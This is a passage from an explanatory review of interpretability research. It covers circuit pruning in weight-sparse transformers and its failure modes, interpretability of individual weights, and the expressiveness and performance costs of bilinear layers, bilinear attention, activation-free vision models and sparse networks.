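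The basic result mostly held up when Drori counted nodes rather than edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of his three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and a simplified version of IOI. Weight-sparse training can therefore reduce the number of nodes in a circuit, not just the number of edges. On the third task, predicting question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

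He then gave the pruning method a nonsensical task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence opening with a male name and "when" after one opening with a female name. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a probability of over 95%. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. A method that only uncovered existing mechanisms should not have found any circuit for the nonsensical task.

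Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. In the pronoun task, a head in the original model attended strongly to the name. The circuit omitted the nodes that controlled this attention, so the pruned head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that were active on names and nearly inactive on other tokens. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

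The most direct test used the simplified IOI task, where the model should complete a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", matching the first name. The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could either match the first name or choose the opposite of the second. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender, and the original model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of those circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun when the genders matched, so they were following a rule that the model doesn't rely on.

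Normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation enlarges what is left, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori froze the normalisation at its values in the original model, the circuits became much larger. Freezing it was not a complete solution, because the circuits generalised better in one model but worse in another.

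Drori concluded that the pruning method is flawed, and that his results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. He mostly used zero ablation, because it gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. He later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The failure rates he found may therefore not apply to Gao's circuits. His criticism also applies less to the bracket circuit, because it correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned model.

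Researchers working on parameter decomposition have seen similar failures and recommend the remedy they use in their own method. Each time, the search would remove a random subset of the nodes outside the circuit, rather than all of them, so that it can't rely on errors that cancel. Alternatively, an adversary could search for the most damaging subset. The adversary should have to choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts. This kind of search should also make it unnecessary to freeze the normalisation.

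### Whether single weights have a meaning

Not pruning at all also avoids the problem. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) tested one MLP weight at a time in otherwise intact models. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave this text to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to predict where the weight matters, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

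They scored a function by restoring the removed weight only where the function is true, and then only where it is false. Suppose that removing the weight increases the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the function is true leaves an increase of 0.001, the function accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the function is false leaves an increase of 0.008, those positions account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens.

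The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed when tested on new text. The stricter test used ten separate samples and required a reliably high average.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense, general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

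The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the looser figures, which are 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. The stricter figures are lower for the sparse models but show a wider gap between sparse and dense models. Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Changing the language model that writes the functions moved the percentages by up to 30 points but did not change the order of the four models.

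Single weights were sometimes more informative than the neurons they feed. For example, one neuron in Gao's model responded to numbers, and its nine input weights had separate functions, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the test. Some may have a clear role that these functions can't express, since they can only check the current token and a few around it. A weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 with functions that used only the current token, because a quotation mark is the same token whether it opens or closes a string. It scored 0.83 when the functions could also check tokens up to eight positions back. The test also shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so passing it falls well short of an explanation like the one for the string-closing circuit.

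### Removing weights after training

Training sparse models from scratch takes a lot of compute. Removing weights from a finished model takes less, and *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether it has the same benefits. The experiments used vision transformers, which classify images by treating small patches as tokens. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, retrained the rest to recover accuracy, and looked for the circuit behind the model's decisions about each of 100 kinds of object.

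The search used a learned mask like Gao's, with two changes that address Drori's criticisms. First, the circuit had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. Second, the normalisation could not enlarge the remaining activations more than it would in the full model. Zhang then compared circuits that matched their models equally well.

| Model | Nodes in the average circuit | Share of the remaining weights in the circuit |
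|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% of weights removed | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% of weights removed | 15.8% | 24.9% |

The circuits in the pruned models contained about a third and a ninth as many weights as those in the dense model, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The number of nodes in the circuits rose slightly, to about 11,700 of the model's 74,160. Without the limit on normalisation, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the dense model's, so searches without it may have exaggerated the benefits of sparsity elsewhere.

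The circuits seem to contain what each class depends on. In a model pruned without retraining, restoring the removed weights inside a class's dense circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%.

This result doesn't contradict Gao's, because it concerns a different procedure. Zhang suggests that a model's computation can form around sparse connections during training, whereas later pruning removes connections from a computation that has already formed. Zhang did not train a sparse vision transformer to test this.

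Sparsity added after training can still help if it comes with new units. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated each weight matrix of GPT-2 small as the product of two sparse matrices, which creates a new layer of units between them, each with few inputs and outputs. After some further training, the result had about the same prediction error and number of nonzero weights as a model they had trained to be sparse from the start. Its circuits worked on all four tasks, but in the sparse-trained model, ablating the circuits for IOI and a Python documentation task had almost no effect or even improved performance.

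That is a poor result for sparse training, but Yan and colleagues' model may not have been sparse enough to have clean circuits. Only about 68% of its weights were zero, compared with up to 99.9% in Gao's models, and Yan and colleagues did not limit the activations.

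## What easier analysis costs in expressiveness and performance

Bilinear layers and sparse weights make networks easier to analyse by restricting what they can do. People who call a restricted network less expressive may mean that it can't represent certain functions, that it needs more parameters to represent them, or that training rarely finds weights that do. These restrictions make few useful functions impossible to represent. They mainly make networks larger and harder to train, and this effect is far greater for sparse weights than for bilinear layers.

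### Products and thresholds

XOR is a small case in which the bilinear layer is both easier to read and more compact. A single bilinear neuron computes it if both of its input weight vectors are (1, −1):

(x1 − x2)(x1 − x2) = (x1 − x2)²

For binary inputs, this is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A ReLU network needs two neurons, for example

ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

One ReLU neuron cannot separate (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its pre-activation is a linear function plus a constant, so its pre-activations on the two pairs have equal sums. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so separating the pairs would require both pre-activations in one pair to be higher than both in the other, which would make the sums differ. The bilinear network needs fewer neurons, but each has two sets of input weights, so both networks use four input weights here.

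A single ReLU can compute ReLU(x − 1), which is zero for every x below 1 and then rises, but no purely bilinear network can compute it exactly, however wide or deep. A stack of L bilinear layers computes a polynomial of degree at most 2^L, and a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable equals zero at no more than d points. A polynomial that is zero on a whole interval is therefore zero everywhere.

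When features are in superposition, a ReLU with a negative bias can remove small interference completely, while squaring only shrinks it. If a feature has size 1 and the interference has size 0.1, squaring reduces the interference to 0.01, and many such remainders can still add up.

ReLU networks have the opposite limitation. Their outputs consist of flat pieces, so they can only approximate x². Suppose a network follows the curve from 0 to 1 with N straight pieces of equal width that meet the curve at their ends. On a piece that starts at a and has width w, the gap between the line and the curve is (x − a)(a + w − x), which peaks in the middle at w²/4. With w = 1/N, the largest error is

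1/(4N²)

The error is 0.0025 with 10 pieces and 0.0001 with 50. A network with one hidden layer needs a neuron for each piece. A deeper network can fold its input repeatedly, so each extra layer of a few neurons doubles the number of pieces and cuts the error to a quarter.

A polynomial can likewise approximate a threshold over a limited range. Between −1 and 1, x/2 + x²/2 + 1/16 stays within 1/16 of ReLU(x). But at x = −3, the polynomial gives about 3.06, while ReLU gives 0.

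### What universal approximation leaves out

ReLU networks and bilinear networks can both approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes. A ReLU network can do this with one hidden layer, if the layer is wide enough. For polynomials, the guarantee comes from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) uses to motivate networks built from products. But a single bilinear layer is quadratic at any width, so a bilinear network also needs depth. It also needs biases or a constant input, because a bilinear layer can't copy its input without them.

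These theorems allow a network of any size. With 512 inputs, there are about 2.9 billion different products of four inputs, including those that repeat an input. Two bilinear layers with 2,048 hidden neurons each have only 6.3 million weights, so they can form only a tiny subset of the polynomials of degree 4. The theorems also don't cover inputs outside the chosen region or show that training will find the right weights. Pearce and colleagues report that a bilinear layer with biases can in theory approximate most mathematical operations, but that training often fails to use this flexibility.

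Huang and Li give an extreme example of expressiveness without learning. The function sin(ax) has only one adjustable number, a, yet there are arbitrarily large sets of whole numbers on which it can produce any pattern of positive and negative signs, given the right a for that pattern. A function this flexible can fit random labels, so a perfect fit is no reason to trust it on new inputs. Their sine networks nevertheless did better than ReLU networks on modular addition, where the inputs are bounded and the task is periodic. The sine networks stayed nearly perfect on sums far longer than those in training, while the ReLU networks fell to chance accuracy.

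### How much nonlinearity trained networks use

If trained networks barely used their elementwise functions, removing them should do little harm to performance. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) tested this by replacing one MLP at a time with the linear map that best fitted its outputs. The table shows the increase in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, for the least and most affected layers tested.

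| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, without its first layer | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

Replacing most middle layers with linear maps hurt performance little, but a few layers in the Pythia models were essential. The linear maps also did well partly because difficult cases were rare. Balogh tried to list the tokens that needed the full MLP in one layer of GPT-2 Medium, but the list failed on other text, where the correlation was only 0.04. Whether a token needed the full MLP depended on its context, so a layer that looks nearly linear on average may still have a nonlinearity that is important for a few inputs.

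Balogh also argues that some MLPs were harmful. After he replaced four of them in GPT-2 Medium with linear maps and fine-tuned the model, its perplexity was 10.2% lower than the original's. But fine-tuning the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, so the replacement seems to have hurt performance. A version that chose between the linear map and the full MLP for each token did best, lowering perplexity by 17.3%. These results make it plausible that a quadratic layer could replace most MLPs with little loss in performance, but the experiments didn't include one.

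### Bilinear layers in language models

Shazeer's 2020 comparison of MLP layers also included a bilinear layer. Lower log-perplexity is better, as are higher scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests.

| MLP layer | Log-perplexity | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 |
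| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 |

The bilinear layer achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement in log-perplexity over ReLU, so most of the benefit of gating came from the multiplication, not the activation function. The GLUE and SuperGLUE scores are noisier, with standard deviations of about 0.2 and 0.4 respectively between runs of an earlier baseline.

Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear and SwiGLU layers in a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. With equal data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for SwiGLU, which needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. The bilinear model's speed advantage depends on the software, and more efficient SwiGLU code could reduce it.

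Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and SwiGLU layers. SwiGLU's activation function is z · sigmoid(βz) with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the function is linear and the layer is bilinear. They lowered β gradually over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, or about 5% higher perplexity. The gap was still shrinking when training ended, and the conversion used only about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training.

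### Replacing attention too

In an informal 2026 experiment, a researcher trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each, combining either SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with either softmax or bilinear attention, and measured how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data than the standard model with SwiGLU MLPs and softmax attention.

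The comparison has several weaknesses. The bilinear attention models had about 10% more parameters because they used a second set of queries and keys. The researcher also treated all training steps as taking equal time, although softmax attention ran much faster because its code was optimised. At the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse. This could mean that they improve with scale, but the researcher thought it more likely that the training settings suited small softmax models unusually well. Overall, he estimated that bilinear attention was between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

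Bilinear attention also has a limit that short texts may not reveal. A head's scores form a table with a row and a column for every token, and each entry is a product of two dot products:

(q1 · k1)(q2 · k2)

If the queries and keys have d coordinates, this equals a single dot product of vectors with d² coordinates. The table's rank, the number of independent rows, is therefore at most d², or 16,384 for d = 128. In a text with more tokens than that, some tokens' scores must be weighted sums of other tokens' scores, at least before the mask that hides later tokens is applied. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which can give the table as many independent rows as there are tokens.

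The same rewriting also lets bilinear attention use less computation on long texts, because its computation can grow as nd³ for n tokens instead of n²d, which is smaller once n exceeds d². *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) reports that earlier attention variants whose computation grows linearly with length did not match softmax on downstream tasks. It expands softmax's exponential as the series 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + … to analyse the difference. A bilinear score resembles only the quadratic term, so bilinear attention may also fail to match softmax.

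### Vision models without activation functions

Researchers have tested products more thoroughly in image recognition. Wang and colleagues removed the activation functions from convolutions and MLPs, and replaced the exponential in attention with a polynomial. The table compares their models with standard ones on ImageNet, an image classification test with 1,000 categories.

| Type and parameters | Standard accuracy | Activation-free accuracy | Difference in computation |
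|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, about 26 million | 83.0% | 83.9% | +23% |
| Convolutional, 57 million | 84.5% | 84.9% | −2% |
| With attention, 26 million | 83.6% | 84.3% | +29% |
| With attention, about 57 million | 85.2% | 85.2% | +1% |

The activation-free models did at least as well as the standard models in each pair, although the smaller activation-free models also used more computation. In a more controlled test, the researchers put their convolution and attention modules into one of the standard models and kept the parameter count and computation equal. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

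The main difficulty was training, because repeated multiplication makes large values larger and small values smaller. Squaring 1.1 ten times gives about 2 × 10⁴², while squaring 0.9 ten times gives about 10⁻⁴⁷. Wang and colleagues controlled this by scaling down each layer's contribution to the sum that passes through the network, which let them train networks of nearly 200 layers. When they used a common alternative with a starting scale of 1, accuracy dropped by 12.8 points. They also found that deep, narrow networks performed better than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters. They conclude that instability, not a lack of expressiveness, had limited earlier polynomial networks.

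Their models still run more slowly than standard ones, because many narrow layers use the hardware less efficiently. The models also keep layer normalisation, which isn't a polynomial. Replacing it with a version that uses fixed averages after training lowered performance by 1.2 points in the 26-million-parameter convolutional model and 2.9 points in the smallest model with attention. Analysing a model exactly from its weights would require this more restricted network, so 85.2% overstates what a fully analysable version could achieve.

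### The price of sparse activations

Sparse activations cost more than bilinear layers, at least in width. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models on TinyStories, varying the number of active neurons K and the MLP's width M, measured as a multiple of the residual stream's width. Their results roughly followed

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

According to this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets that increase. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that very sparse models don't have to perform worse.

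That comparison is between two sparse models, however. The main sparse model, with 8 active neurons, had 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times the 1,024 in the dense model with the same loss. Most of the extra neurons are inactive on any given token, but the model still has to compute every pre-activation to find the eight largest. Very wide layers also waste neurons. At twice the width of the main model, 23% of neurons were almost never active.

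### The frontier for sparse weights

Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off for sparse weights by plotting each model's prediction loss against the average number of edges in its circuits for their 20 Python tasks. The best combinations they found form a frontier, where one measure can improve only if the other gets worse.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero moved a model along the frontier, making circuits smaller but raising the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved the frontier, giving both smaller circuits and a lower loss. The wider model can represent everything the narrower one can, and each of its neurons has fewer connections on average.

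Training for longer lowered the loss but usually made the circuits larger, so it did not generally improve the trade-off between the two. The result also depends on how one measures interpretability. In another test, Gao and colleagues allowed each node in a circuit only two possible values, to see whether the circuit could work with simple on-off features. Models with more nonzero weights tended to do better on this test, the opposite of the result for circuit size.

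Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in its units for dense matrix multiplication, but only about 60 trillion elsewhere. Scattered nonzero weights don't fit the faster units, so the chip either spends most of its work multiplying by zero or uses its slower units.

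Training is also inefficient because weights set to zero can become nonzero again, so the method has to calculate gradients and store the optimiser's running averages for every weight. Better software and training methods could reduce the inefficiency. But Gao and colleagues argue that even a specially designed chip couldn't make these models as efficient as dense ones, because connecting weights in arbitrary positions to the arithmetic units takes extra space. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

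### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Interpretable networks need not be less expressive. For XOR and modular addition, the bilinear solutions are simpler and use fewer neurons than the ReLU ones. Widening a sparse model improves both its expressiveness and its circuits, though it takes more computation. A restriction becomes a serious drawback when it excludes something the task needs, such as a sharp threshold, or when current hardware runs it inefficiently.

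There is convincing evidence that bilinear MLPs sacrifice little performance in models with up to about a billion parameters. In the experiments that trained them from scratch, they needed at most 6% more data than SwiGLU, and they did better than ReLU in Shazeer's comparison. The evidence is weaker for a whole transformer, since bilinear attention has had only the informal test above and removing ordinary normalisation clearly hurt performance in vision models.

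The performance penalty may also grow with scale, which these comparisons can't rule out. Their language models are all far smaller than the largest current ones, and a few isolated sizes aren't enough to distinguish a constant 5% penalty from one that slowly increases. That would require scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute across many model sizes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, but for models with a built-in module for concepts, which is a different design from a bilinear layer. Depth could also increase the penalty, because instability compounds with every multiplication. The vision results show that careful training can control this instability in networks of nearly 200 layers, but not that the same methods work for large language models.

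The penalty for sparse weights is already too large for them to compete. Gao and colleagues expect their method will never produce or fully explain a frontier model. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls the penalty "a terrible cost" and treats the need to train new models as a drawback worth accepting for clean circuits.

Gao and colleagues instead propose building a series of sparse models for scientific study, with abilities up to GPT-3's. If sparse and dense models use similar circuits, researchers could learn from the sparse ones what to look for in the dense ones. Some evidence suggests that the circuits are similar. Both kinds of model share the bracket circuit's weakness on long lists, and they predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. But different mechanisms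 can produce similar errors, and the plan would take a lot of compute. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so at the current penalty a sparse equivalent would need between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶.

A company might also accept a smaller, less efficient model for a narrow task where reliability matters more than general ability, if engineers could check how it works. Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse models with bridges on important narrow topics such as deception. Both uses depend on the networks being readable enough to check. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable descriptions for only about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in their sparse models. The researcher who trained the 500-million-parameter models says he can't yet interpret even a bilinear transformer the size of GPT-2 small.
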